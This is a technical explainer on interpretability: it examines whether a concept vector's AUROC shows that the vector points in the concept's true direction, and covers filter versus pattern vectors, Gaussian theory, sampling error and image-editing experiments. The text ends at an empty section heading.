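# What AUROC does and does not show about the direction of a concept vector

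## Concept vectors, AUROC and the claim that connects them

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that stands for something a person would recognise, such as a necktie in a photograph or the truth of a sentence. Researchers use concept vectors to find out what a network has learned, test whether a concept affects its predictions, and change its output by shifting its internal state along the vector. Most of these uses only work if the vector points in the right direction. Nobody knows that direction in advance for an ordinary network, so researchers tend to check how well the vector separates examples that have the concept from examples that lack it, which is easier. They usually score this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is widely used, but it is less clear how far a high score is evidence that the vector points in the right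 direction.

### From labelled photographs to a vector

Given a photograph, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the photograph's activation at that layer. A layer with 512 neurons puts every photograph at a point in a 512-dimensional space. Concept vectors rest on the assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions in this space. This assumption doesn't always hold. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They argue that the hypothesis can be tested only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

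Suppose that "necktie" has a direction in some image network. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, including "Wearing Necktie". A researcher runs the photographs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and divides them into two groups by the necktie label. There are two common ways to get a vector from these groups.

One way to get a concept vector is to train a linear classifier on the two piles of activations. The classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the activation "necktie" if the total is above zero. Researchers call a linear classifier that works on a network's activations a linear probe. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary between the piles. The weights form a vector perpendicular to that boundary, and this vector serves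 as the concept vector. It is a filter vector, since training chose its weights to separate the two classes.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017, presented at ICML 2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this recipe and the name "concept activation vector", or CAV. Part of its appeal was that a user could define almost any concept by supplying examples. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine, with random images as the contrast. They also warned that a random set of images yields a CAV too, because the fitting procedure always returns some vector. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discarded concepts whose measured effect on the network varied too much between runs.

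The other way is to average the activations in each pile and subtract:

v = (mean activation with necktie) − (mean activation without)

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use regression to predict the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. They prove that for yes-or-no labels this gives the difference between the two classes' mean activations. They call the result a pattern, hence the name "pattern vector".

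The two recipes can disagree even on a very small example. Take a made-up layer with two neurons and six photographs.

| Photograph | Necktie | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | yes | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | no | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | no | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean activation is (4, 2) with a necktie and (2, 2) without, so the pattern vector is (2, 0), which points along neuron 1 alone. A hard-margin support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. Its weights here are proportional to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the pattern vector.

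### AUROC by hand

To score a photograph against a concept vector, multiply the activation and the vector number by number and add up (the dot product, or projection). AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen photograph with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, where a tie counts as half:

AUROC(v) = P(v·a⁺ > v·a⁻) + ½ P(v·a⁺ = v·a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation of a random example with the concept and a⁻ that of a random example without it. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off moves. That area equals this probability. Statisticians know the same quantity as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, and Pahde and colleagues use this equivalence to put error bars on their scores.

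Only neuron 1 counts along the pattern vector (the vector's length doesn't affect the ranking), so the necktie photographs score 6, 4 and 2 and the others score 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each necktie photograph with each of the others gives nine pairs. The necktie photographs that score 6 and 4 rank higher in all three of their pairs. The one that scores 2 ranks higher in one pair, lower in another and ties in the third, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 3 + 1.5)/9 = 0.83. Along the classifier's vector, the necktie photographs all score 2 and the others all score 0, so the AUROC is 1. Whether that makes the classifier's vector the better direction depends on what produced the numbers. If a necktie adds 2 to neuron 1 and does nothing else, while brighter lighting raises both neurons equally, then the pattern vector points in the necktie's direction and the classifier's vector is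 45 degrees off.

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than a coin toss. It is tempting to treat 0.5 as the score of a meaningless direction, but in practice the bar should sit somewhat higher. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that arbitrary directions in several language models averaged 0.599. When two groups of activations differ along many dimensions at once, almost any direction picks up a little of the difference. (An average above one half also implies some selection, of sign for instance. A vector with AUROC 0.6 has a reverse with AUROC 0.4, and random vectors left as drawn would average out at 0.5.)

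### The proxy claim

Kim and colleagues checked their concept vectors by sorting images. They ranked pictures of neckties by similarity to a vector for "model women", found women wearing neckties in the top three places, and took this as a sign that the vector reflected its concept. AUROC is a numerical version of this kind of check.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) explicitly connects AUROC to direction. It adjusts the vectors for many concepts together so that they overlap less, while monitoring AUROC, averaged over the concepts, "as a proxy metric for directional correctness". The paper gives two practical reasons for monitoring AUROC. Doing so guards against an adjustment that ruins the vectors for their original purpose, and a drop in AUROC can signal when to stop. The method starts from pattern vectors, and the paper notes that their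 dot products with activations still measure how well a concept separates, even though the vectors were not computed as predictors.

AUROC is also a natural choice because it takes little compute, just one dot product per example and a sort, and uses labels the researcher already has. It doesn't need a threshold. A pattern vector is a difference of means, which comes without a cut-off, so measuring accuracy would require choosing one. AUROC also doesn't need a ground-truth direction, which for most concepts in most networks doesn't exist in any usable form. Finally, it shows when a vector points backwards, which makes ordinary training mistakes like swapped labels easy to spot. Reversing the pattern vector in the example above lowers its score from 0.83 to 0.17.

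In other papers, the inference tends to be implicit. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses AUROC to score a "correctness direction", meant to predict from a question alone whether a language model will answer it correctly, though it also reports the angles between directions learned on different datasets. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compares three ways of extracting directions for an animal's age and sex from an image network. The two trained classifiers agree closely in both AUROC and direction over the later layers. The third method, the difference of means, peaks at an AUROC of only 0.77 for sex, and the paper describes it as recovering the concept substantially less well. That is fair if recovering a concept means telling males from females. But it doesn't follow that the difference of means points less closely along the concept, and the six photographs above are a counterexample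 to that inference.

Some researchers distinguish between a vector that classifies a concept accurately and one that represents its direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces how a language model builds up a concept, uses the plain difference of means as the direction to trace. It uses a second vector, corrected for how the activations vary within each class, only to measure accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) even states that it does not consider CAVs to be ground-truth concept directions.

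### What "correct" could mean

"Correct direction" has at least three meanings, each comparing the concept vector with a different reference, so a vector can be right in one sense and wrong in another. The comparison is usually made with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

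Calling a necktie vector correct may mean that it points from the mean activation of photographs without neckties to the mean activation of photographs with them. This reading is the closest to how Erogullari and colleagues define a concept activation vector, and they give no separate formula for directional correctness. But it makes AUROC hardly necessary as a proxy, because anyone with the labels needed to compute it can also subtract the two means and directly measure the angle between that difference and the vector.

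A more demanding meaning is that the vector matches the change in activation when someone adds a necktie to a photograph and changes nothing else. Pahde and colleagues obtain such reference directions by pairing images with and without an artificial concept, such as a timestamp on a picture of a skin lesion, and subtracting one activation from the other. In language, the classic pairs are words like "king" and "queen", and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) likewise describes a concept's direction as the difference between representations that differ only in that concept.

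The mean difference and the edit direction come apart when neckties keep company with other things. Imagine editing the necktie out of every photograph that has one. Then:

difference of means = (average change caused by the necktie, among wearers) + (difference between wearers and non-wearers that remains after the edit)

In CelebA the remainder is substantial, because neckties appear mostly on men and often together with beards. A vector that includes the remainder will still rank the CelebA photographs well, and may even rank them better because of it. The remainder is zero on average if neckties are assigned to people at random, which an experimenter can do with synthetic images but hardly ever with existing photographs.

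The third meaning concerns what the rest of the network does with the activation. A direction is correct in this sense if the later layers use it to produce the output. Kim and colleagues had this in view from the start. Their "conceptual sensitivity" is the slope of a class score, say the score for "zebra", as the activation moves a tiny step along the vector for "striped":

S = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the class score as a function of the activation a. This need not agree with the edit direction either. If the next layer in the toy network computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2, its output is most sensitive along (1, −1), even though putting on a necktie moves the activation along (1, 0). The classifier's vector would then be a good account of how the network reads the concept and a poor one of what a necktie does to the activation.

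Lee and colleagues make the same distinction. They separate the formation of a representation (whether a feature has become linearly decodable at some layer) from its use (whether later computation relies on it), and complain that the literature often conflates the two. Park and colleagues tried to connect them in 2024 by showing that three notions of linear representation coincide under a suitable definition of angle: edited pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. But as Lee and colleagues point out, this result concerns the final layer of a language model, and most probing is done at earlier layers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) treats decodability and use as separate stages. It first tests whether the correctness of a model's reasoning is decodable, on 115,367 generated traces, and then whether interventions along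 the resulting directions improve the reasoning. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of the researchers who wrote the proxy sentence, state in *ICON decomposition* that "decodability does not imply use".

Faithfulness concerns how the model uses a concept. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's internal computation, and *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness for a single concept in nearly the same way. The two groups disagree about how to measure it. Li and colleagues shift the activation slightly along the concept vector, or remove its component along that vector, and record how much the output changes. Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion because nobody knows how to delete one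 concept without disturbing others, and because the altered activation may be unlike those the network normally produces. They instead test whether a linear combination of concept scores can reproduce the model's outputs. Both methods use the network's outputs, but AUROC does not, so each concept vector would keep exactly the same AUROC if every layer above the chosen one were given random weights.

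## Theory: what an AUROC value implies about an angle

The AUROC calculation uses only projections and labels, so what a score implies about direction depends on how activations scatter around their class means. Statisticians have solved the simplest useful case exactly, where both classes have the same Gaussian scatter and differ only in their means. In that case, the highest-scoring vector usually doesn't point from one class mean to the other, but under one further condition a higher score does mean a smaller angle to that direction.

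### The formula and the vector that maximises it

Let d be the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. We also treat d as the concept's true direction, which assumes that no correlate (such as the beards that often accompany neckties) contributes to it. Let S be the covariance matrix of the noise, which has each neuron's variance on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how much each pair of neurons varies together.

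Now project the activations onto a vector w. The scores in each class have a Gaussian distribution with variance wᵀSw, and the two class averages lie w·d apart. Draw one example from each class and subtract the scores. The difference is also Gaussian, with mean w·d and variance 2wᵀSw, because the variances of independent quantities add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC(w) = Φ( w·d / √(2wᵀSw) )

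Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.977 at x = 2. In *ROC curve analysis for functional markers*, Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández (2024) derive the formula for two classes with different covariance matrices. The sum of the two matrices then replaces 2S.

The formula is a ratio of signal to noise. A vector can score well because the class means are far apart along it or because the noise along it is small, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

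To find the best vector, substitute u = S^½w. The denominator (leaving out the factor √2) becomes the length of u, and the numerator becomes the dot product of u with S^−½d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that limit when the vectors are parallel. So AUROC is highest when w is proportional to S⁻¹d, where it equals

AUROC(S⁻¹d) = Φ( √(dᵀS⁻¹d / 2) )

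The vector S⁻¹d is Fisher's linear discriminant, which Fisher derived in 1936 as the combination with the largest ratio of between-group to within-group variation. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes that maximising AUROC under these assumptions gives the same vector. Su and Liu's *Linear Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (1993) shows a stronger result: Fisher's vector detects the most true cases at every false-alarm rate when the classes are Gaussian with proportional covariance matrices.

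*ROC curves for LDA classifiers* (2025) shows that the entire ROC curve depends on w only through the ratio w·d / √(wᵀSw). Ranking vectors by accuracy at the midpoint, or by the detection rate at 1% false alarms, would therefore give the same order as ranking them by AUROC.

### A vector 39 degrees off that scores higher

This example uses the two-neuron layer again, with more realistic noise. A necktie adds 3 to neuron 1 and does not change neuron 2. Lighting adds the same random amount, with variance 1, to both neurons, and each neuron also has independent noise with variance 0.25. Then d = (3, 0) and S = [[1.25, 1], [1, 1.25]].

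| Vector w | Angle from d | w·d | wᵀSw | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 27° | 3 | 2.56 | 0.907 |
| (1, 0) | 0° | 3 | 1.25 | 0.971 |
| (1.25, −1) | 39° | 3.75 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
| (1, −1.6) | 58° | 3 | 1.25 | 0.971 |

The true direction, (1, 0), scores 0.971. Fisher's vector, (1.25, −1), is 39 degrees away but scores 0.999, because its negative weight on neuron 2 subtracts most of the lighting. Rotating further subtracts too much, so the lighting returns with the opposite sign, and the score falls back to 0.971 at 58 degrees, where the vector is (1, −1.6). Every vector between (1, 0) and (1, −1.6) scores higher than the true direction. Rotating the other way lowers the score quickly, and a vector 27 degrees off on that side scores 0.907, less than the one 58 degrees off.

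Training a classifier produces the same tilt. Pahde and colleagues analyse this kind of noise and compare vectors that separate the class means equally well but pick up different amounts of it. They prove that logistic regression favors, in expectation, the vector that picks up less noise, and that a hard-margin support vector machine does too, given enough examples and a condition on the vectors' lengths. Their formula for the vector with the least noise gives (1, −0.8) here, which has the same direction as Fisher's vector but a different length.

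Fisher's vector can point away from the concept's direction even when the noise is uncorrelated. Suppose a concept adds 1 to each of two neurons whose noise is independent with variance 1, so that d and Fisher's vector both point along (1, 1). If neuron 1 is then multiplied by ten, the concept's direction becomes (10, 1), while Fisher's vector becomes (0.1, 1) because larger values need a smaller weight. The two are now 79 degrees apart. Fisher's vector still has an AUROC of 0.841, while the concept's direction has only 0.762. Pahde and colleagues prove the general version of this result for logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. They recommend rescaling the neurons before training a classifier, a step they say researchers commonly skip.

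The maximum tilt between d and Fisher's vector depends on how uneven the noise is. If κ is the variance in the noisiest direction divided by the variance in the quietest, the cosine between the two vectors can be as low as 2√κ/(κ + 1). In the lighting example κ is 9, so the tilt can reach 53 degrees. If κ were 100, it could reach 79 degrees.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before researchers working on artificial networks did. They record brain activity through many channels, such as EEG electrodes, and train linear classifiers to tell one mental state from another. They commonly took a large weight on a channel as a sign that the brain region behind it was involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, argue that a channel can have a large weight when the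 region is not involved and a small weight when it is, and that a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut the wrong tissue.

Their simplest example is like the six photographs scored earlier. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat and channel 2 records only the heartbeat, so the best classifier again has weights (1, −1). In another example, the class means lie 3 apart along channel 1 and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weights are (1, 2), which put twice as much weight on channel 2 even though its mean is the same in both classes. This weight vector lies 63 degrees from the difference of means, which is the correct direction. By the formula above, the weight vector has an AUROC of 0.9995, compared with 0.982 for the difference of means.

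Haufe and colleagues explain the discrepancy by distinguishing two kinds of model. A forward model describes how the signal produces the data:

x = a·s + noise

where x is the recorded data, s is the signal's strength and a is its pattern, meaning how much each channel changes when the signal changes. A backward model goes from the data to an estimate of the signal, ŝ = w·x, and w is its filter. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern is the best vector for amplification alone, but suppression requires turning away from the strongest noise, and the final weights mix the two. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, make the same point about concept vectors when they note that the direction which best separates two groups need not point from one to the other.

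A filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues prove that

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. Multiplying by Σ gives the covariance between each channel and the filter's output, so a channel that serves only to cancel noise gets a value near zero. In the necktie example with equal numbers in each class, Σ is the noise covariance plus a quarter of ddᵀ, or [[3.5, 1], [1, 1.25]]. Multiplying Fisher's vector (1.25, −1) by this gives (3.375, 0), which points along neuron 1 as it should.

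The conversion works this well only because that filter was optimal. Multiplying another filter, (1, −1.6), by Σ gives (1.9, −1), which is still 28 degrees off. If someone mistakes the true direction (1, 0) for a filter and converts it, the result is (3.5, 1), which is 16 degrees off. The conversion describes whatever the filter extracts, so any lighting left in the filter's output also ends up in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point in a remark after their theorem, where they say that the pattern is only as correct as the decomposition of the data that the classifier provides.

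A researcher with yes-or-no labels can subtract the class means without using a classifier. The conversion is more useful to someone who has only the trained weights and a sample of unlabeled activations.

Activations in language models do seem to contain the kind of noise that makes filters and patterns point in different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looks for directions that indicate whether a model followed the user or the system prompt when the two conflicted. It compares the difference of means, a version corrected for the noise covariance, and logistic regression. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three separate the outcomes cleanly, but only scores along the difference of means remain correlated with the largest source of leftover variation. The plots use a different layer for each method, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

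Filters are also less reproducible. *S⁻¹d* multiplies the least noisy directions by the largest factors, so small errors in estimating the noise there can change the vector's direction a lot with little effect on its score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compares the two least similar versions. For the weight vectors, the median cosine is 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. It is 0.99 for both the converted pattern and the difference of means.

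*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) finds a larger gap when it splits the data in half by topic. For last-token activations on English text in the model it labels E2B, vectors from the two halves agree at 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for probe weights. For Yoruba, neither method gives a repeatable direction (0.105 and −0.016). The paper acknowledges that the ranking of the two methods might depend on the choice of layer and on a fixed penalty on the probe's weights. A reproducible vector may still be wrong, because beards can enter the difference of means in every sample.

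### When a higher score does mean a smaller angle

Suppose that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and the neurons' noise is uncorrelated. Then wᵀSw is σ² times the squared length of w, and the formula reduces to

AUROC = Φ( D cos θ / √2 )

where θ is the angle between w and d, and D is the distance between the class means in noise standard deviations. For a fixed D, the score rises whenever the cosine rises. AUROC then ranks vectors by direction correctly, and Fisher's vector and the difference of means coincide. The noise along d itself may be larger or smaller than the rest without disturbing this order.

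When d lines up with one of the noise's principal axes, d has the highest AUROC, but a vector at a larger angle to d can still score higher than one at a smaller angle. For example, three neurons might have independent noise with variances 1, 1 and 25, and the concept might add 3 to the first. A vector tilted 45 degrees from d towards the second neuron would then score 0.933, while one tilted only 30 degrees towards the noisier third neuron would score 0.756.

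Even with perfectly even noise, AUROC becomes less informative as the classes move apart, because Φ flattens out near 1.

| Distance between means | AUROC at 0° | at 45° | at 60° | at 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.597 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.688 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.9998 | 0.890 |

When the class means are 10 standard deviations apart, an AUROC of at least 0.99 requires 10 cos θ / √2 to be at least 2.326, which means cos θ must be at least 0.329. Every direction within about 71 degrees of d meets this condition. With 50 examples per class there are 2,500 pairs to rank, and projecting onto a vector 60 degrees off would misrank about 0.5 pairs on average. In many samples, both that vector and the correct one would score exactly 1.

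A layer with many neurons can reach a high separation, such as ten standard deviations, by combining neurons that each separate the classes only weakly. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2026) discusses this effect in disease prediction from brain scans, where each measurement carries a little information and the best linear classifier combines it. If a layer has 512 neurons with independent noise, and the concept shifts each neuron by only a fifth of its standard deviation, a single neuron has an AUROC of 0.556 and all of them together have 0.9993. A vector that uses only half of the neurons is 45 degrees off, but still has an AUROC of 0.988.

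When noise is even across directions, a saturated AUROC such as 0.99 is strong evidence that a vector is partly aligned with the concept's direction, d. In 512 dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to d, and a random vector has less than a one in a trillion chance of being within 71 degrees of it. A difference between 0.99 and 0.98, however, is little reason to prefer one vector over the other.

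### From a score to a range of angles

With uneven noise, a score still sets a limit on the angle if the researcher knows how small the noise can get. Call the smallest variance in any direction λ. Since wᵀSw can't fall below λ times the squared length of w, the formula gives

cos θ ≥ Φ⁻¹(AUROC) · √(2λ) / ‖d‖

for any AUROC above 0.5, where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ and ‖d‖ is the length of d. In the necktie example λ is 0.25, the variance along (1, −1). A score of 0.971 therefore limits the angle to 63 degrees, and the maximum score of 0.999 limits it to 42. The vectors in the table that reach these scores are up to 58 and 39 degrees off, so the limit isn't far from the truth.

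In a real layer the limit is much weaker. Some combinations of neurons hardly vary, which brings λ close to zero, and when there are fewer examples than neurons the estimated λ is exactly zero. The right-hand side then vanishes, leaving only cos θ > 0. Under the Gaussian assumptions, an AUROC above 0.5 still shows that the angle between w and d is less than 90 degrees, so steering along w moves the activation at least partly in the right direction.

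### Length, threshold and prevalence

A concept vector's length doesn't affect the ranking, so AUROC can't show how long the vector should be. This doesn't matter for measuring angles, but it does for steering, where a vector that is too short has no visible effect and one that is too long can push the activation far outside its normal range.

AUROC also doesn't show where to put a cut-off. If all activations shift by the same amount when the researcher moves to new photographs, the ranking within the new set stays the same, but a cut-off chosen on the old set may classify nearly everything as a necktie.

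AUROC also does not depend on prevalence, the share of examples that have the concept, because it always compares one example from each class. In the Gaussian case, a vector with an AUROC of 0.99 allows a cut-off that flags 95% of the photographs with neckties and 5% of those without. In 10,000 photographs of which 1% show a necktie, this cut-off flags 95 of the 100 with neckties and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only 95 of the 590 flagged photographs, or 16%, show a necktie. If half of the 10,000 photographs showed neckties, 95% of the flagged ones would.

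In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) wrote about radiologists' readings of scans and saw AUROC's omission of the patient mix and the consequences of each kind of error as deliberate. They thought these factors belonged to the decision and should be kept separate from the intrinsic ability to discriminate. This seems right for judging a direction, since the change a necktie makes to an activation shouldn't depend on how many people in the dataset wear one. But the omission is serious for a monitor that searches millions of outputs for a rare concept.

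### Sampling error

Everything so far has assumed an unlimited supply of examples. With a finite sample the AUROC itself is uncertain, and Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for it:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n⁺ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n⁻ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n⁺n⁻) }

A is the AUROC, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept. Q₁ is the chance that two random examples with the concept both outrank one without it, and Q₂ is the chance that one example with the concept outranks two without it. Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which they found slightly conservative in the range that usually matters.

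For an AUROC of 0.90 and 50 examples per class, the standard error is 0.032, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. Hanley and McNeil give an example of about this size, in which one reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 51 of them abnormal, and reached an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032.

The difference between two vectors' AUROCs is even less certain. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.032 and the vectors are scored on separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 0.045. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 228 examples per class for each measurement to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.90 and 0.95. Detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.925 requires 960.

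Researchers who compare concept vectors normally score them on the same examples. An unusually hard example lowers both AUROCs, so part of the error cancels in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) derives the correction for paired data and reports that it can make the comparison considerably more sensitive. For instance, if the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.045 to 0.020.

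When noise is equal in every direction and the class means are 2 standard deviations apart, a perfect vector has a true AUROC of 0.921 and a vector 30 degrees off has 0.890. With 50 examples per class, that gap is about one standard error of a single score, so a researcher would often fail to tell the two vectors apart, even though AUROC ranks directions correctly in this case. A larger sample would fix this problem, but in the necktie example it would only make it more certain that the wrong vector scores higher.

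These calculations don't apply to an AUROC measured on the examples that produced the vector. Huang, Qin and Fang warn in *Optimal Combinations of Diagnostic Tests Based on AUC* that such scores are too optimistic, and favour cross-validation, which fits the vector on one part of the data and scores it on another. The problem is extreme for concept vectors because layers have so many neurons. With 512 neurons and 60 photographs, a linear classifier can almost always separate the photographs perfectly however they are labelled, even at random. The training AUROC is then 1 and gives no information about the concept.

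### Where the Gaussian assumptions fail

AUROC is a ranking probability however the data are distributed, as Hanley and McNeil stress. But relating it to an angle requires an assumption about the distributions, and real activations can violate that assumption in several ways.

The two classes may scatter differently. If photographs with neckties are mostly formal portraits, their activations probably vary less than those of all other photographs. Bianco and colleagues show that the vector with the highest AUROC is then (S₁ + S₀)⁻¹d, where S₁ and S₀ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. But different metrics no longer agree on the best vector. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) describes a family of solutions of the form

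(λS₁ + (1 − λ)S₀)⁻¹d

in which λ, here a number between 0 and 1, depends on how one balances the two kinds of error. AUROC corresponds to λ = ½. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false alarms may end up with a vector at a different angle from the same activations.

A concept may also change the spread without changing the mean. Then d is zero and, as Bianco and colleagues point out, every direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in the Gaussian model. Their medical data nearly fit this case. They compare heart-motion curves from 270 patients, some of whom developed heart problems during breast cancer treatment. The two groups have similar average curves over most of the cardiac cycle, but the curves of patients without heart problems are more spread out. For such data, Bianco and colleagues recommend a quadratic rule, which can use differences in spread. An AUROC of 0.5 in every direction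 therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent from the layer.

The distributions may not be bell-shaped. Many image networks replace negative values with zero, so a single neuron's values pile up at zero and trail off on one side. A projection adds up the values of hundreds of neurons, which often brings its distribution closer to a bell shape, but not always. Liu, Liu and Halabi warn in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* that the linear combination that is best for Gaussian data can perform substantially worse on other data, so S⁻¹d may no longer give the highest AUROC.

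Even a vector with a high AUROC can point more than 90 degrees away from the difference of means. Suppose all examples without a concept score 0 along a vector, while 90% of those with it score 1 and the other 10% score −20. A random example with the concept scores higher than one without it 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. But the mean score with the concept is −1.1, which is below the mean of 0 without it, so the vector is more than 90 degrees from the difference of means. AUROC counts each outlier as one misranked example no matter how far out it lies, whereas its effect on the mean grows in proportion to its distance. A plot of the projected scores would show the outliers.

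## Experiments in which the concept's direction is known

Pahde and colleagues edited concepts into three sets of images and used the resulting changes in activation as reference directions. They then measured each concept vector's AUROC and its angle to the reference direction. The vectors with the higher AUROC were at larger angles to the reference directions.

### Editing a concept into an image

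One of the three sets is ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. Pahde and colleagues printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs and on no others, so that a network could learn to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. They also took 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted them into five age groups, and brightened 20% of the X-rays in one group. The last set, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds assembled from parts. They made ten classes, each defined by a single part (such as a yellow beak of a certain shape or a red wing), and chose all other parts at random, so a network can only tell the classes apart by the defining part.

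The reference direction for image i is the change that the edit makes to its activation:

rᵢ = a(image i with the concept) − a(image i without it)

A concept vector's alignment is its cosine similarity to rᵢ, averaged over the images. A bird without a beak would be unusual input for a network trained on FunnyBirds, so in that dataset the defining part was replaced with a random alternative. The reference vector for a beak therefore points from "some other beak" to "this beak".

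### AUROC and cosine on the same vectors

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the pattern vector had a significantly higher cosine to the reference than the filter vector from a support vector machine. This held on all three sets of images. The filter vector had the higher AUROC. Pahde and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't list the values. They found the same trends in six other convolutional networks and with three other linear classifiers.

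The Gaussian formula showed that the best-separating vector can point the wrong way, and these results show that it does so at every depth in trained networks.

Part of the gap comes from differences in scale between neurons. Filter vectors had larger errors for neurons whose activations varied more, but pattern vectors did not. Rescaling the neurons before training brought the filter vectors closer to the reference, though the pattern vectors were still closer. Correlated noise, like the lighting in the necktie example, probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

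Labelling errors also affected the filter vectors more than the pattern vector. As Pahde and colleagues wrongly labelled more images as having a timestamp, the filter vectors' alignment dropped quickly. The pattern vector's alignment stayed high, because if a fifth of the images labelled "timestamp" are random images without one, the difference of means shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction.

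### What a wrong angle does to a sensitivity test

Kim and colleagues' TCAV test uses conceptual sensitivity, the slope of a class score along the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of images with the concept for which this slope is positive, so a score of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent influence on the class.

Pahde and colleagues used a classifier that computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2 and a concept that adds the same amount to both neurons. The concept can't affect the output, so the correct slope along its direction is zero. They then added a distractor and rotated it through 180 degrees. The output's slope along the pattern vector stayed at zero throughout, but its slope along the support vector machine's vector changed with the rotation, even though the concept and the classifier stayed the same.

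A numerical example shows how little AUROC helps in finding the concept's direction. Suppose the concept adds 1 to each neuron, the distractor has variance 1, and further noise has variance 0.25 in every direction. If the distractor lies 45 degrees to one side of the concept's direction, the vector with the highest AUROC tilts 34 degrees away from the concept. It scores 0.939, compared with 0.876 for the true direction. If the distractor lies 45 degrees to the other side, the best vector tilts 34 degrees the other way and again scores 0.939. But the slope has opposite signs in the two cases, so the concept seems to favour the class in the first and count against it in the second.

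The TCAV score is brittle in this example. A linear classifier has the same slope for every image, so even a tiny tilt moves the score to 0 or 1. A pattern vector from a small sample would have the same problem, so the size of the slope is more informative than the score.

FunnyBirds provides a test on real networks, because a network that classifies these birds must use the defining parts. Pahde and colleagues report how far each TCAV score lies from 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. Pattern vectors reached this maximum in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a more recent image network. Filter vectors scored lower in both, although most detected the part in unseen images with accuracy above 0.9. In a third network, ResNet18, every kind of vector reached the maximum. The slope in that network was positive at all 49 positions of the layer's image grid, so noise at irrelevant positions had less effect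 on the total.

Because this measure is a distance from 0.5, it ignores the sign, and a vector that gave the wrong sign for every image would also score the maximum. For some birds, VGG16's filter vectors wrongly gave a negative total slope for a wing that defines the class. Testing for significance doesn't solve the problem. Pahde and colleagues retrained each vector 500 times on different subsets, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and almost all TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5, including those from filter vectors.

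### What it does to shortcut removal

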